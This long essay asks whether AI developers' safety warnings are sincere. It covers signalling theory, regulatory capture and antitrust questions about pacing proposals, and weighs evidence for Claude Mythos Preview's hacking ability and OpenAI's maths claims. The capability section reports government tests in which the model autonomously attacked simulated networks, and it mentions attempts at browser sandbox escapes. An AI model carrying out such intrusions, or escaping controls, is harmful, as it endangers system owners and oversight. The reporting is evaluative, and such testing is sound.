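|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

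The cost in the last row is reducible. Making a model's internal workings easier to understand is expensive at the start, but a developer can recover some of the money if it uses this understanding to find faults. Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments and found that each could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when costs were low.

A sender with bad intentions can bear some of these costs too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk and instalment costs would do little, because an aggressive state would bear them, wait until it was strong enough and then do as it liked. It would also gain more from being trusted than a peaceful state would. Companies have less at stake than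 nuclear powers, but a developer that planned to drop its precautions once regulators trusted it could still build a good testing laboratory first. Patell and Guest thought reducible costs were more promising, such as assets in escrow that the sender loses if it breaks its commitment, but these work only if the sender would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

*Decoding Intentions* applied the scheme to Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023, according to NDTV. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an instalment cost. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue and showed it was willing to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They considered OpenAI's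 system card for GPT-4 a less successful signal of responsibility. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

Amodei has since given the same reason for the delay. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports his view that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Few outsiders knew the model existed in 2022, so Anthropic could not have been holding it back for publicity, which makes the episode stronger evidence of motive. But nobody knew before ChatGPT how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up rather little. The strength of the evidence depends on what the company expected to lose at the time, and Amodei was describing the loss with hindsight.

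### Why restraint is better evidence of caution than of power

Withholding a model says little for its power, but it says more about the developer's caution.

Suppose an excellent model would earn its developer 10 and a mediocre one 1, and that the excellent model would do ten times as much harm. A cautious developer values avoiding the harm at 12 for the excellent model and 1.2 for the mediocre one. An indifferent developer values it at 2 and 0.2. Any developer that withholds either model also gains 2 from flattering publicity.

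| Developer and model | Harm avoided plus publicity | Sales lost | Net gain from withholding | Withholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, excellent | 14 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Indifferent, excellent | 4 | 10 | −6 | No |
| Cautious, mediocre | 3.2 | 1 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Indifferent, mediocre | 2.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |

If all four cases are equally common, an observer who learns only that a developer has withheld its model should raise the probability that the developer is cautious from one half to two thirds, and lower the probability that the model is excellent from one half to one third. If the observer also knows that the model would have sold well, only caution explains the decision to withhold it, so restraint is most convincing when demand for the model is clear.

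Publicity weakens the inference because, once it is worth more than 8, the indifferent developer also withholds its excellent model, and the observer learns nothing from the withholding. Developers can also withhold models for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as a shortage of computing power or fear of lawsuits.

Mythos Preview would probably have sold well, but its announcement brought enormous publicity, and Anthropic was selling a newer model of the same class about two months later. The quiet delay of 2022 is arguably better evidence of caution, though far fewer people have heard of it.

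### When an appearance of good intent carries information

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, examined beneficence signals in general, which are any signs, deliberate or not, that a developer's technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock argued that such a signal is informative only if it goes together with good conduct. A statement of ethical principles is not informative on its own, because a careless company can publish the same statement.

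Some animal signals are harder to fake than others. Thomson's gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which a slow gazelle would struggle to do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. The more of these mimics there are, the less reliably the colours indicate poison. Signals that take a lot of resources can also deter some fakers, provided that honest senders have enough resources to send them.

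A published safety framework is weaker evidence that a developer is careful if careless developers publish them too. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90 per cent of the careful ones and 30 per cent of the careless ones publish a framework. Seeing a framework then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. If customers and regulators start rewarding frameworks, more careless developers will write them. Once 80 per cent of careless developers publish one, seeing a framework raises the chance to only 53 per cent. Rosenstock linked this kind of decline to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

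This is a problem for the race to the top. Amodei wants companies to compete on safety, so he wants caution to pay. Fortune notes that Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more responsible company, and a company that issues warnings voluntarily presumably prefers the results to those of keeping quiet. But the more caution pays, the more indifferent companies will adopt it too, until restraint no longer distinguishes the sincere ones, Anthropic included. The public might not mind, since Rosenstock thought that outsiders cannot detect intentions anyway, and that the best hope was to place demands on companies so that behaving well is rational.

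### From sincere people to company policy

Outsiders may learn very little about a company from the honesty of its staff. Rosenstock observed that the people who write a company's ethical principles can be sincere and the document can still be useless for predicting what the company will do. It becomes useful only if something inside or around the company makes the company follow it.

Early in 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, replacing its own commitments with a commitment only to match competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Nothing in that explanation suggests that the original promises were insincere. But they did not constrain the company much, since it could rewrite them without driving investors away. Patell and Guest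 call the underlying problem a type shift. A signal can accurately describe the sender's intentions when it is sent, but those intentions can change later because different people take charge or the same people change their aims.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she described Anthropic as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also thought the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harms from existing chatbots. This second criticism is compatible with sincerity, since Anthropic could have been honestly worried about the wrong harms.

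Selection could produce a similar result without anyone lying. Coxon found the argument for carrying on inadequate and left, while Hubinger, who shares much of his fear, stayed. If this happens often enough, the remaining staff will mostly be people who believe that the danger is real and that their own company should keep building. Those who hold shares also have a financial reason to believe that building should continue. Coxon told Mills that the companies sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

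Staff may also overrate what they have made. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes the developer Mo Bitar, who mocked the part of the Mythos system card in which employees record their impressions of the model. He compared the employees to "parents at a kindergarten recital". Bitar meant this as an insult, but he was describing infatuation rather than fraud, and infatuated employees could exaggerate a model's power in good faith.

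Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, so knowing what Anthropic's leaders believe about the danger is not enough to predict what the company will do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objected to entrusting him with so much power. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

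## The view that talk of danger is a bid for favourable rules

Some critics think Amodei wants to slow the race because Anthropic is winning it. In their view, developers talk about danger to persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that weaken competition. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. An executive who sincerely fears the danger can still prefer the version of a law that hurts competitors most.

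### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

A company may have a commercial reason to ask for rules that it will have to obey. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off. The company gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading company's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2. The leading company then earns $1 more on every unit it still sells.

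Fixed costs can burden a small company more because it has fewer sales to spread them over. Ojha writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that big laboratories can hire lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller ones "get the bill". In the following invented example, a law requires every developer to spend $30 million a year on testing and audits.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
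|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10,000 million | $100 million |
| Profit before the law | $2,000 million | $20 million |
| Compliance cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.3% | 30% |
| Profit after the law | $1,970 million | −$10 million |

The small developer now loses money and closes. If ten like it close, customers who were spending $1 billion a year have to go elsewhere. If the large developer wins a fifth of that business and keeps half the new revenue as profit, it earns an extra $100 million in return for the $30 million it spends. But if the customers switch to free models instead, the large developer loses money because of the law.

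In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model that fails safety tests, or revoke its deployment. Revocation would be a further problem for developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They cannot recall copies that thousands of people already have, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off.

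A law that helps particular companies still needs public support, and Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes one source of it. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they closed legal shops for the day. In the capture account of AI, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The analogy is imperfect because bootleggers ignored the law, while developers would have to comply with it.

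### The pacing proposals and the charge of capture

The best-known person to make this accusation is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 names on the first day, including staff at smaller venture-backed laboratories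 such as Thinking Machines. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Under the proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

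At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous releases and training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period on its own and had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

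VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits that day. They were not all asking for the same thing, however. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) pointed out in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI's essay proposed shared limits on capability without naming a waiting period, an enforcer or any role for government. This makes it hard to count OpenAI as a supporter of the law Amodei described.

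Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks had already replied to the September essay by telling the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm, than have officials approve models. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

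His challenge to slow down without conditions is a better argument. A developer that fears its own pace can slow down without anyone's permission, although it would lose ground to competitors by doing so alone. Anthropic has met the challenge only in a small way. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He estimated that the 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Both men may be right, since a delay can weaken the company's position in the race and still do little for safety.

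The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word, because big companies have no need to capture rules that they originated. On this view, the relevant evidence is in the text that companies propose rather than in the conduct of regulators.

### The request for permission to slow down together

A joint slowdown could benefit the largest developers without harming any small one. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research to keep half of a market. If both cut their spending to $6 billion and neither loses customers, each saves $4 billion a year, but customers wait longer for better models. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such bargains, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the same law might also prevent a verified pause agreed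 for safety. American courts have been wary of safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that price competition among its members would endanger the public.

Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cited the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not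 to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs object neither to a company slowing down by itself nor to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would hurt other firms, so such a suit could not target the conduct that Sacks complains about. It requires a private agreement, and publicly praising an essay falls short of promising to keep to a particular limit.

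Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A company that obtained both an exemption and new regulations could raise its smaller rivals' costs and compete less hard with its larger ones. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the exemption the companies sought as broad, but Amodei had not described his request that way. Some senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

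The companies may not need an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors, who were antitrust experts, whether a slowdown agreed for safety deserved special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Because the Chamber chose the contributors, their answers are informed opinion and not a representative survey. They agree with Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), which had argued in March that policymakers already had the tools to permit safety work among competitors.

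### Who would bear the burden

Amodei answered the capture charge in his August exchange with Baker, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million. In the invented example above, an exemption at that level removes the law's whole benefit to the large developer, because the small developer pays nothing and stays in business while the large one is $30 million poorer.

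He slightly overstated the exemption. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but any company that trains a model with enough computing power must publish a transparency report. A threshold also doesn't help a challenger that has just crossed it. The same $30 million compliance cost would take 5% of revenue from a developer earning $600 million, which is a more serious competitor than a start-up.

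Amodei also argued that pacing would hurt the leaders' business, because Anthropic's preferred version would limit the best models and leave other companies free to catch up. Whether the waiting period would do this depends on its wording. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in April. If both must wait three months before using their models for research, Anthropic starts in April and the rival in July, so Anthropic keeps its lead. If the wait binds only the first company to reach a given level, both start in April and the lead disappears. The November proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves open what they must be greater than.

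In September, Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This does not strictly contradict what he told Baker, because a plan can hurt the leading developers collectively while preserving their ranking. But a company in first place would want that ranking preserved.

Some of the rules Anthropic favours clearly burden its rivals more than itself. It supports US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which limit Chinese developers and require almost nothing of a company that buys its chips in the US. It has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was missing from an industry letter in defence of open-weight models, though the company replied that it had never sought to ban them.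 Anthropic gives national security reasons for these positions, and they may be good ones, but a purely selfish company in its place would take the same positions.

Support for stricter rules extends well beyond the companies. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, backs mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wants a longer waiting period than Amodei does. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and said that the driver should stop. Neither sells a frontier model. Their support shows that the case for regulation does not rest on the developers' word, but it doesn't rule out self-interest among the developers, because the Baptists in Yandle's theory are sincere. The disagreements between the campaigners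 and the companies are more revealing.

### What the developers lobbied for

They disagreed sharply in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

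Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company said it would revise the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had been advocating for months into legislative text and left out some that it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but still thought it a bad sign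 that Anthropic would offer such terms as a starting point.

This is the strongest evidence for the capture view, and it points to a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. The draft would have appealed to Anthropic mainly because it placed a light burden on the company. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more demanding rules. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had changed its mind, yielded to the backlash, or always meant the draft as an opening offer.

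OpenAI's public and private positions have differed too. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, which many people took as a bid to keep competitors out. The following month Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, saying that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed its November 2026 essay with Altman. In 2025 he and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had both funded Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against state AI laws.

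Meta has seldom warned of catastrophe, and it has fought rules more openly. It opposed SB 1047 as a threat to open models, refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and then put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. A company that expected heavy regulation to cripple its competitors would have little reason to spend money opposing it, so the lobbying by OpenAI's president and by Meta counts against the idea that leading developers in general want heavy rules. The lobbying fits better with a wish for weak rules, which Meta has pursued without relying on warnings of danger.

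## Whether the announced capabilities were real

Lawmakers drafting rules for dangerous models and investors seeking powerful ones both depend on developers' descriptions of what the models can do. Some of these descriptions can be tested, whatever the motive behind them. Outsiders have done the most testing on Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model, it claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The evidence is much stronger for the leap in writing exploits.

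### Mythos as an attacker

Before the launch, Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran different ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview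 finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, which also lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say how the model would do against good defences. The model failed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

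In May, AISI tested a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had finished before, in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in three.

The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. GPT-5.5 did match the first version AISI tested, at three completions each. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, explained that this was an early internal version and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger model. The first government test therefore understated the capabilities Anthropic was announcing.

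Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have produced a model this good around November. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of the jump came from four benchmarks. Anthropic had written one and supported the development of two others, so the index is less independent than it looks. But the jump also appeared on the fourth, AISI's pair of simulated attacks, which Anthropic did not design. The model was therefore unusually capable, even if Anthropic also gained from its warning.

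### Mythos as a finder of flaws

Anthropic's most quoted claim in April was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws. Such a count means little until someone removes the false alarms and sorts the rest by severity.

False alarms waste maintainers' time. If a maintainer needs two hours to check a report and only one report in ten is right, confirming each real flaw takes an average of 20 hours. If nine in ten are right, it takes a little over two. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported that only a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly been "unwanted slop" that took far more effort to answer than to produce.

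The severity of the flaws a scanner finds matters as much as whether they are real. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* about a different AI scanner that reported 45 findings in his code. Of these, 41 were real, but they were so trivial that he thought about leaving the programme.

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier called the evidence a "highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* because it left out how often Mythos had flagged sound code. Anthropic published data on this in May. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had by then examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated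 them. The April sample may have included reports of every severity, so the 89% and 62.4% figures may not be directly comparable, but the May figure comes from a much larger sample.

| Where Mythos Preview searched | Reports examined | Real security flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects (findings the model rated high or critical) | 1,752 | 1,587 | 1,094 |
| Cloudflare's main systems | Not published | 2,000 | 400 |
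| Firefox 150 | Not published | 271 | 180 |
| curl | 5 | 1 | 0 |

By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical. Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of those ratings, but if the findings they reviewed were typical, about 3,900 of the ratings were correct, so "thousands" was a fair estimate.

Even a high rating does not mean that an attacker could use the flaw. Mozilla assigns the rating based on how the browser crashes and generally does not build an exploit to check. A single such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser confines each website's code and an attacker has to break through several layers. In Mozilla's logs, the model also repeatedly tried a kind of escape that an earlier redesign of the browser had blocked. To let outsiders judge, Mozilla published twelve of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, including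 one about a flaw that had been in the code for 20 years.

Curl was a harder test because people had already searched its code with several AI tools, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes in under a year. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the Mythos report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After some hours of checking, his team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he stressed that he could speak for only one project. He also praised the report's clear descriptions of about twenty lesser bugs, which included hardly any false alarms.

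Later events count against the explanation that Mythos found little in curl because there was little left to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort after the Mythos scan led to fixes for 18 flaws, four of medium severity and the rest low. One was 25 years old, so it was in the code when Mythos examined it, and Mythos apparently missed it. However, a single scan, which Stenberg did not run himself, is a small sample of what the model can do.

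### Better model or bigger search

Even if every reported flaw were real and serious, the total would not show that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier models. Searching ten times as much can reveal many more flaws even if the model is no better. Epoch AI found that newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws across 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners free use of the model, so spending on searches had probably risen sharply.

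Mozilla's experience shows how hard it is to separate a model's contribution from that of the methods used with it. Firefox went from 20 or 30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In between, Mozilla had also built a system that ran many copies of a model in parallel, each searching one file and checking the possible flaws it found. The system had already found an "impressive amount" of flaws with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credited both the better model and its own better methods, and did not estimate how much each contributed.

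Some evidence compares models more directly. The Decoder reported that XBOW, a security company with early access, found in its own test that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But the start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Epoch AI judged that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought the clearest gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

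*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had worried most about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. That skill was also a main reason for restricting the model. The company's stated reason for caution therefore rests on its best-supported claim. The publicity focused more on the number of flaws, for which the comparison with earlier models is weakest.

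Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos and other Claude models. Reviewers had examined 6,376 and found 94.2% valid, but that share includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%.

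The share fixed was about 14% in May, when Anthropic counted only serious flaws and said that the usual 90 days for repairs had barely begun. Those 90 days have now passed for the older reports, so they no longer explain why flaws in those reports remain unfixed. Many maintainers are overworked volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Other maintainers may have decided that the flaws were not worth fixing. The dashboard does not show how often each of these reasons applied.

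### OpenAI's mathematics

A mathematical proof is easier to check than a security claim because publishing the proof endangers nobody. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an unreleased model, each with a proof in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every logical step. Readers who doubted the results could run the checker themselves. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000.

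On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In April, Anthropic gave the number of attempts for some of its searches for software flaws. For example, about a thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings. It gave no such figure for the thousands of severe flaws as a whole, so readers cannot tell how much of that total came from the model's skill and how much from the amount of searching. OpenAI's count of 372 still combines full solutions with partial progress, and important problems with minor ones, much as a count of software flaws combines different severities.

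OpenAI warned that results in the manuscripts might contain errors if they had no formal proof, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Published counts of the formal proofs differ. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, or 22%, two days after the release. In November the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share with checkable proof code at about 45%. By either count, most of the manuscripts needed human readers to check them.

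Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of errors less than 24 hours after the release. Three in 722 is a very low error rate, but it is only a minimum, because readers had had just one day to check the manuscripts. The quick withdrawal does show that errors in public proofs can be found quickly. Any competent mathematician could have caught OpenAI's mistakes, whereas Stenberg's team needed access to curl's code and long experience with it to reject four of five findings.

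OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription at the time. While the model stays private, outsiders cannot confirm that estimate, or how much people helped, from the proofs alone. A customer deciding whether to pay for the model would care about both, even though neither affects whether a formally proved theorem is correct.

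### The Erdős claim and the Olympiad

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. His site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet.

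That criticism is a little harsh, because finding a forgotten paper that settles a listed problem is useful, and the solutions were correct. Weil was wrong to call them new. Nobody can establish that a solution is new by checking the proof. That takes knowledge of the literature, and in this case someone who had it happened to notice the claim.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946. Bloom was among the mathematicians who put their names to a paper verifying it, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). He had exposed the first claim, and asking him to examine the second gave it credibility that OpenAI could not have supplied alone. OpenAI has not always waited for outsiders to check its results. When it tried its model on First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had devised to test AI, an OpenAI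 researcher reported that the model had solved at least three of them "in our estimation", in addition to two solved earlier.

The dispute over the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was about who had graded the answers and when the companies announced their results. On 19 July, OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. It had asked three former medallists to grade the proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, but the contest's official coordinators had graded its answers. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' unpublished marking guidelines.

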